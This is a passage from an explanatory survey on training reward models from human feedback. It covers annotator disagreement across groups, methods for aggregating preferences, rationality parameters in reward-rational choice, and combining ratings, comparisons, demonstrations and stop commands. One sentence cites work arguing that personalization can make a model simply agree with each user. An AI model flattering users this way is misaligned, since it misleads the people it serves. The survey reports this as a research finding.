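| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

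For example, annotators disagreed about whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved a 356-word answer or a 53-word one. Errors contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements, so treating every minority vote as a mistake discards many legitimate opinions. HelpSteer3 reports that sharp dissenters were usually mistaken, which is compatible with this finding because a lone outlier is more likely to be wrong than half of a divided group. Classifying the causes of disagreement also takes judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other (0.58 to 0.59, where 0 is chance).

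Opinions differ more widely on controversial topics. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models, whose responses the participants rated on a slider. The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this variation reflects the topics people chose, but differences remained even among people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

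Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the US population as a whole did at least as well as when a representative group of 100 did, but non-white people did worse. An average for the whole population would not have shown this. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others.

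### Disagreements that similar answers hide

People can't express a preference for a response they aren't shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four responses to everyday prompts, including some written to reflect traditional or secular values and others to emphasize security or self-expression. People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the 21 language models the researchers tested gave less varied responses, and their English responses covered only 41% of people's preferences.

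If a model writes four answers independently, they are likely to reflect similar values. On average, only 15% of such sets contained a traditional response. Asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers had an AI judge choose the responses that best matched a given value and trained models on those choices. Fine-tuning with the ordinary sets barely moved the models toward the value, while models trained with the more varied sets beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge labeled the data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make values easier to learn, but not that people would like the resulting models.

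The team at Meta used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study the spread of opinion directly. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices.

### How the treatment of disagreement changes the model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. The researchers used DPO to train seven small models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in different ways. GPT-4o mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

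| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to agree or disagree | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. It also provided more training data, but that is probably not the main reason, because averaging left only one rating per answer and did almost as well. The majority vote was at a disadvantage because three raters choosing among five ratings often produce no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. The unanimous set was also much smaller than the others, and the agree-or-disagree version dropped neutral ratings. The researchers made both coarser scales by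 merging points on the original one, so people might have answered differently if they had used those scales themselves.

They conclude that preserving disagreement improves both safety and inclusion. The results support the safety claim better than the inclusion claim, because GPT-4o mini applied one definition of toxicity to every answer and nobody asked minority raters whether the models suited them.

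The models' scores also depended on whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. GPT-4o mini's scoring may simply be closer to one group's judgments, so these differences don't show that the group's judgments are better.

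### Choosing how to resolve a disagreement

#### Averaging

Averaging ratings produces one model for everyone and takes strong feelings into account. The main objection is that there is no agreed way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A student would make the same choices if all of that student's benefits were twice as large, so we can't tell from choices whether one person's 3 is more than another's 1. In the Pell Grant example, the option with the highest average benefit changes to A if each unit for the 40 students is worth less than half a unit for the others.

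Rescaling ratings to correct for strict and lenient raters doesn't make them comparable between people, because it assumes that everyone's benefits vary by the same amount. Asking what people would pay, as Whitfill and Slocum did, gives a common unit, but a dollar means less to a rich student than to a poor one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Averaging also gives more influence to raters who exaggerate by using only the highest and lowest scores.

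Defenders can reply that developers can't avoid such comparisons. Using a majority vote is also a decision about how to weigh people, because it counts a mild preference the same as an urgent need. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not developers chose it deliberately.

#### Keeping a distribution

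A distribution lets developers see that an answer is divisive before they decide what to do about it. They could, for example, reward only answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable. In the Pell Grant example, this would favor B, which is only slightly worse for the 60 students. But such a cautious rule can give a veto to a small group with unreasonable demands, and the distribution doesn't show who is in that group or why they object. Current reward models also often fail to identify divisive answers.

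#### Training for groups or individuals

When people disagree about length or tone, a developer can give each person what they prefer. Another option is jury learning. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes it as predicting each annotator's judgment and letting developers set how much weight each demographic group gets. This at least makes the weights explicit.

However, groups are poor substitutes for individuals. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training for individuals needs a lot of data from each person, but the median annotator contributed only 6 conversations in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment. Personalization can also lead to flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent many views across the population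 and still just agree with each user. Developers also can't use personal preference to decide whether a model should answer a dangerous request, because the answer may harm other people.

#### Asking for reasons and writing a principle

The reasons people give for their feedback can show that two people understood the prompt differently, or that one of them missed an error. If they do want different things, developers can use the reasons to write a principle that says what the model should do. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes one way to do this, Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model helps interview people about what matters in a particular situation and combines their answers into a statement they endorse. As with Anthropic's constitution, people can then read the principle and object to it.

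But people may agree on a principle only because it is vague or uncontroversial. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. Their ratings for the importance of reflecting their values averaged 54 and varied widely. The ratings were also only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular responses. Data for learning from reasons is limited too. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which trains models on each annotator's label and explanation, notes that few datasets contain both disagreement and distinct reasons.

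Developers can handle different kinds of disagreement in different ways. They can check disputed errors against a source, let users choose the length of answers, and write a common rule for dangerous requests. When a prompt is unclear, the model can ask what the user meant, though AI judges may give that response a lower score. In a test in *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.5 to responses that covered several interpretations.

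## Combining several formats in one training signal

One person's feedback can also be inconsistent, for example when someone rates summary A higher but picks summary B in a comparison. Developers who collect several formats therefore need a rule for merging them. Two shortcuts are to convert everything into pairs, as Yu and colleagues did, or to train on one format after another, as with the HelpSteer2 reward model that learned from ratings first and comparisons second. Neither shortcut determines how much a rating should count against a comparison. A more systematic approach treats all the feedback as evidence about a single hidden reward and infers which rewards would have led people to give that feedback.

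### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that people who give feedback choose one option from a set, even if nobody lists the options. In a comparison, the options are the two outputs. A person who switches off a robot could have let it continue. The robot can learn from that choice as it would from a comparison, provided it knows which behavior each option represents. Switching it off represents following the route so far and then standing still, while leaving it on represents following the route it had planned.

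The probability that a person chooses option c is then e^(β · r(c)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options, where r(c) is the reward of the behavior that c stands for and β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, people choose at random. If one of two options is better by 1 unit of reward, people choose it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

| Feedback | Options | Probability of the feedback |
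|---|---|---|
| Comparison: "A is better" | A or B | e^(βr(A)) / (e^(βr(A)) + e^(βr(B))) |
| Correction | The corrected version C or the original O | e^(βr(C)) / (e^(βr(C)) + e^(βr(O))) |
| Stop command | The halted route H or the full planned route F | e^(βr(H)) / (e^(βr(H)) + e^(βr(F))) |

With β at 1, the first row is the Bradley–Terry formula. The other rows have the same form because each has only two options, but some feedback involves many more. Someone who pushes a robot's arm to correct it could have pushed in any direction, so Jeon and colleagues put every possible push in the denominator. For an instruction, the alternatives are the other things the person might have said. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still.

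A model learns distorted rewards if it is wrong about which options a person considered. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a LessWrong post, describes this as a mismatch between the person's options and those the robot assumes. Suppose an editor makes a quick fix that raises a summary's reward from 0 to 1, and never thinks of a full rewrite worth 3. With β at 1, and with the fix and the unchanged summary as the only options, the editor has a 73% probability of choosing the fix. If the model wrongly includes the rewrite, that probability drops to 11%, and training to fit the editor's choice will make the model overrate the fix or underrate the rewrite.

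Numerical ratings fit this scheme less naturally, because a score of 4 doesn't stand for any particular output. It is simpler to model them separately, treating a rating y as the reward r plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the probability of the rating is proportional to e^(−(y − r)² / (2s²)). Up to a constant, its negative logarithm is the squared error divided by 2s², so a smaller s gives ratings more weight.

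Jeon and colleagues combine formats by multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces of feedback and applying Bayes' rule. This assumes that, once the reward is known, one piece of feedback gives no further information about another.

### A comparison and a rating combined

Suppose there are only three possibilities for the rewards of outputs A and B, all equally likely at first. A judge says that A is better and gives A a rating of 2. Here β is 1, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

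| | r(A) = 2, r(B) = 0 | r(A) = 0.5, r(B) = 0 | r(A) = 0, r(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of "A is better" | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| After the comparison | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relative chance of rating A as 2 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| After both | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Each update multiplies the current probabilities by the row of chances and rescales them to add up to 1. The comparison mostly lowers the probability of the third possibility, in which B is better. It barely separates the first two, since A is better in both. The rating separates them because a score of 2 would be surprising if A's reward were only 0.5. This single rating distinguishes the two about as well as three more comparisons in A's favor would.

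Jeon and colleagues showed the same kind of narrowing with a simulated robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They began with a hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes. Many other rewards fitted those scenes equally well, but some sent the arm too close to the person in new scenes. One corrected movement and one comparison ruled out enough of these rewards that every remaining one produced the right movement in all four scenes.

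The environments where feedback is collected matter as well as its formats. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that resolving the ambiguity may require a second environment.

### Setting β for each format

Jeon and colleagues also let an algorithm choose which format to request. In grid worlds with flawless simulated feedback, it did best by asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later. Other researchers had already used this order as a rule of thumb. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the rule can fail when people make mistakes.

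Demonstrations provided more information than comparisons when people were careful (a high β), but less when they were careless, even though β was the same for both formats. A careless demonstrator may take any of a huge number of routes, many of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the algorithm can pick two routes whose difference is informative, so even an unreliable answer is somewhat useful.

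People are also unlikely to be equally reliable in every format, since steering a robot can be much harder than picking the better of two routes. Researchers still often set β to 1 for every format. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it separately for each one. They told a simulated person what reward to aim for, collected feedback, and chose the β that made the feedback most probable. Four such rewards, with five pieces of feedback each, were enough for the learner to do about as well as one that knew the true β.

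Setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low. The three possibilities in the table show why. Suppose the first is true, but the judge slips and picks B. If the learner assumes a β of 1, the probability it gives the first possibility falls from 33% to 10%, and four correct comparisons put it back ahead of the second. If the learner assumes a β of 5, the probability falls to about 0.004%, and catching up takes more than 90. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. But if people never make mistakes, a low β still leaves the true reward among the best explanations of their choices.

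Estimating β also helped with some systematic biases. It improved learning from simulated people who were shortsighted or who noticed only the most intense moments of a route. It didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes, because no value of β describes their behavior well. A lower β makes the learner give less weight to a biased format but doesn't remove the bias.

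In a test with seven people, participants gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and answered easy comparisons. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose between the two formats, because it could use the estimates to identify demonstrations as unreliable and request comparisons instead. The test was small and used only a grid world, but the result agrees with the simulations.

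### Averaging separate reward models

Another approach is to train a reward model on each format and average their scores. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested this in ten simulated environments, including six with walking or swimming robots and three with highway traffic. They generated 10,000 pieces of feedback in each of six formats:

- ratings of short stretches of behavior from 1 to 10;
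- comparisons of two stretches;
- demonstrations by a well-trained agent;
- corrections, in which such an agent takes over from the same starting point and does better;
- descriptions, which give an average reward for a group of similar situations;
- comparisons of two such groups.

The reward models for ratings and descriptions used squared error, and the others used the Bradley–Terry loss. Demonstrations were also turned into pairs, with each demonstration marked as preferred over random behavior.

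Other formats matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many of the environments. The two kinds of description generally worked best, though demonstrations did better in the swimming task. Descriptions also held up better when the researchers added errors to the feedback. These results are encouraging for richer formats, but people can't easily average the true reward over thousands of similar situations, as a program can.

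Metz and colleagues then averaged all six reward models, either equally or with more weight on those whose predictions were less uncertain. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, the combination matched the best single format. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single format and sometimes did worse.

Which formats are combined seems to matter more than how many. In preliminary runs on HalfCheetah, every pair of formats that left out corrections did better than either format alone. Adding corrections, the weakest format in those runs, made the combinations worse.

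But developers can't easily tell in advance which format is weak. In the Humanoid task, agents reached nearly expert performance with reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward. In the Ant task, a reward model closely followed the true reward but produced a poor agent. Developers therefore can't rely on accuracy on recorded behavior to choose the weights.

### Inferring one reward from four formats

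Averaging combines the models only after each has drawn its own conclusions. *MAVRL* (2026) trains a single reward model on all the formats at once. It covers comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop commands, and each training step works as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a situation and an action, and predicts the reward along with how uncertain the prediction is.
2. The algorithm draws a possible reward from that range.
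3. It calculates how probable each piece of feedback would be if that reward were correct, with a separate formula for each format.
4. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the network to raise the total, with a penalty for moving far from a neutral starting guess.

A second network estimates the long-term value of each action, because demonstrations and stop commands depend on consequences as well as immediate rewards.

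The formula for ratings doesn't assume equal steps between scores. It places boundaries along the reward scale, and the probability of each score depends on where the reward lies relative to them:

P(score k) = sigmoid(upper boundary − r) − sigmoid(lower boundary − r)

If a score of 3 covers rewards from 0.5 to 2, an output with a reward of 1.2 gets a 3 with probability 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36. The algorithm learns the boundaries, so the gap between a 3 and a 4 can be larger than the gap between a 4 and a 5.

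One paper models a person as more likely to stop the agent as its mistakes accumulate. Earlier, Jeon and colleagues had treated a stop as a choice between two routes, and Ghosal and colleagues as a choice among all the moments when the person could have stopped the agent. The three papers therefore use different formulas for the same stop command, and each formula would lead to a somewhat different reward.

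The table shows how well agents performed after training on the learned rewards. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with few rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
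| Acrobot (swinging a pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

No single format was best in every task, while the combination was best or tied for best in four of the six. It also did much better than averaging separate reward models, which scored 54.9 in the cliff grid and 59.9 in LunarLander. Part of its lead over single formats comes from having more feedback, since it used the full amount of all four. When the total number of examples was the same, combinations still matched or beat the best single format in the three tasks outside the grids. In the grids, using one informative format for all the examples was often better than dividing them among all four.

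Joint training also protected the agent from some kinds of bad feedback. When the simulated judges answered comparisons more randomly than the model assumed, a reward model trained only on comparisons fell from 80 to 20 in the grid with few rewards, while one trained on all four formats fell from 100 to 90. Errors in ratings and stops did similarly little damage to the combined model.

Demonstrations were the exception. When the demonstrator was less reliable than assumed, the combined score in the cliff grid dropped from 100 to 38. Each grid had 384 reliable comparisons, ratings and stops, but one overtrusted demonstration outweighed them all. Training on more formats did not remove this danger, which Ghosal and colleagues describe.

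All these experiments involve agents in simulated control tasks, and the only people who gave feedback were the seven participants in the study by Ghosal and colleagues. The main *MAVRL* experiments also favored the method, because the simulated judges matched the model's assumptions except in the tests with deliberate errors.

### Difficulties with language models

When researchers use joint inference with language models, writing a realistic formula for each kind of human feedback on text is a harder problem than the models' size. Size alone doesn't prevent them from using it. *MAVRL* extends a method for learning from demonstrations and notes that others have already used that method to train reward models for language.

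#### Incomparable scales

A reward model trained on comparisons and one trained on ratings can produce very different numbers, as they did in the HelpSteer2 project. Suppose the comparison model scores two summaries −10 and −14, and the rating model scores them 2 and 3. The averages are −4 and −5.5, so the first summary ranks higher. If the developers divide the comparison scores by 8 before averaging, the averages are about 0.4 and 0.6, and the second summary ranks higher.

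In their preliminary runs, Metz and colleagues rescaled every model's scores to the same average and spread. This stops a model with larger scores from dominating, but it also gives a model whose scores barely differ between outputs as much influence as one whose scores reflect large, real differences.

The learned boundaries in *MAVRL* are a better solution because they connect ratings and comparisons to the same reward, but inaccurate boundaries can distort the result. If they map a rater's 4 to a reward of 4 when the rater meant 2, the probability of the first possibility in the three-way example rises to 99% instead of 79%. People differ in how strictly they score, so one set of boundaries won't fit everyone, and learning separate sets requires many ratings from each person. A rater may also mean different things by a 4 for a poem and a 4 for a proof. Experiments using simulated raters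 with fixed habits don't test for these problems.

#### Different reliability

People judging the same text can be more reliable in one format than in another. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with marked passages, annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better, so a combined signal should probably weight their marks more heavily than their comparisons.

The most direct proposal is to estimate β for each format, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but this is hard to apply to text because it requires a known reward. Researchers can tell a participant that red squares earn 2 points and blue squares lose 1, but they can't give an annotator an exact rule for scoring summaries. They also can't estimate β from comparisons alone, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged.

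Developers could approximate the calibration by planting errors, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, and measuring how often people notice them in each format. But how well people find planted errors may be a poor guide to how reliably they judge tone. One value per format is also crude, because the same judge may compare two short replies carefully and skim two long reports.

Developers can also drop weak data instead of weighting it. In *A Framework for Fine-Tuning LLMs using Heterogeneous Feedback*, Aponte, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on datasets with numerical, binary or multi-dimensional labels. They report that using a high-quality and diverse subset improved instruction following and reduced bias at the same time. Selection does not require a precise β, but it does require some other measure of quality, which can have its own biases.

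#### Counting one opinion twice

When a judge prefers summary B and writes that A misreports the vote, the comparison and the critique express the same opinion. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent counts that opinion twice. In the three-way example, the comparison raised the probability of the first possibility to 50%. Treating a critique that only repeats the verdict as a second comparison would raise it to 63%, though the critique adds no information.

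Different forms of feedback may often overlap in real data. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzed HelpSteer3 and found that scores and written reasons added little to what the choice itself revealed about the majority's verdict. A model that treated all three as independent would produce greatly overconfident reward estimates and give more weight to people who write explanations than to people who only vote.

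The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the comparison by the probability of the critique given both the reward and the comparison. A critique that only repeats the verdict then adds no information, while one that identifies an error still does. This calculation requires a model of what people write after choosing, which the two-option formulas don't provide.

The closest published proposal, by Jeon and colleagues, deals with a related dependence. When people can choose between formats, their choice is itself informative. In the proposal's example, a robot is heading for lava, and a person can correct its route or switch it off. If every available correction also crosses the lava, a sensible person switches the robot off. If the person corrects the robot instead, this suggests that reaching the goal is important. The model has two stages, one for choosing the format and one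 for choosing the feedback within it, each with its own rationality parameter.

In simulations, the two-stage model learned more from the same feedback than a model that ignored the choice of format. But it did badly when people chose the format at random and it assumed they had chosen thoughtfully. Text annotators often can't choose the format because their instructions tell them what to provide, and users may click a thumbs down because it takes less effort than writing a complaint. Jeon and colleagues say their model could take effort into account, but developers would have to measure how much effort each format requires.

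Some reward models trained on critiques avoid double counting more simply, by using the human verdict to check whether an assessment is right and the critique only to check whether its reasons are good. This works because the two kinds of feedback measure different things, so it doesn't help when a rating and a comparison both measure overall quality.

#### Conflicts between formats

Bansal and colleagues found that people's ratings and comparisons contradicted each other for 14% of pairs. Combining the two can hide such a conflict. Suppose the judge in the three-way example rates A as 2 but says that B is better. The comparison alone would give the third possibility the highest probability, 60%, while the rating alone would give the first 68%. Together, they give 35%, 36% and 29%, almost the same as before any feedback, so the model can no longer distinguish two strong but opposing signals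 from no signal.

Developers can detect conflicts between formats by fitting each format separately before merging them. Deciding what to do next is harder. Metz and colleagues gave more weight to models with lower estimated uncertainty, but the combination still performed poorly in Walker2d, and they suspect the uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. *MAVRL* lets reliable formats outweigh a faulty one, which works well if the conflict comes from random errors and the learner doesn't overestimate the faulty format's reliability.

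Both methods assume that all the feedback reflects one true reward. That assumption fails if the format changes what people pay attention to, as it did for the dense response in Bansal's study, which did well in comparisons but badly in ratings. Neither group of annotators made an obvious mistake. A larger sample would measure both preferences more precisely but wouldn't resolve the conflict, much as more data wouldn't resolve a disagreement between people who want different things.

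Another option is to keep the signals separate. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes methods such as Rewards-in-Context, which put several reward scores into the model's prompt so that users can adjust the balance after training. This suits trade-offs between named qualities, such as detail and brevity. It is less useful when ratings and comparisons conflict about overall quality, because users have no reason to ask for an answer that does well on ratings rather than comparisons.

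#### Information lost in conversion

Developers can avoid most of these problems by converting all feedback into one format, but this loses detail. Tayal and colleagues arrange methods for training on written feedback by how much they compress it. The methods range from training a model with the whole critique in its prompt to reducing the critique to a preference or a single number. Reducing a critique of summary A in this way removes the correct vote count.

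The best conversions keep the detail of the feedback in the pairs, as CH-Wang and colleagues did with their step-by-step rewrites. The two versions in a pair differ mainly in one passage, so the pair shows where the problem was. However, it preserves the annotator's reason only if the rewrite reflects it. If the model misunderstands the comment and makes the passage worse, the training data still labels the new version as the winner. The pairs also give every repair the same label, whether it corrects a dangerous error or a clumsy phrase.

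Developers can preserve more information by training on each format with its own loss and adding the losses together. Hübotter and colleagues did something similar for very small models, but they had to choose the relative weight themselves. Such a weight is easy to tune for one model and one task, but it doesn't measure how reliable the feedback is, so developers have to tune it again when the judges, the task or the model changes.
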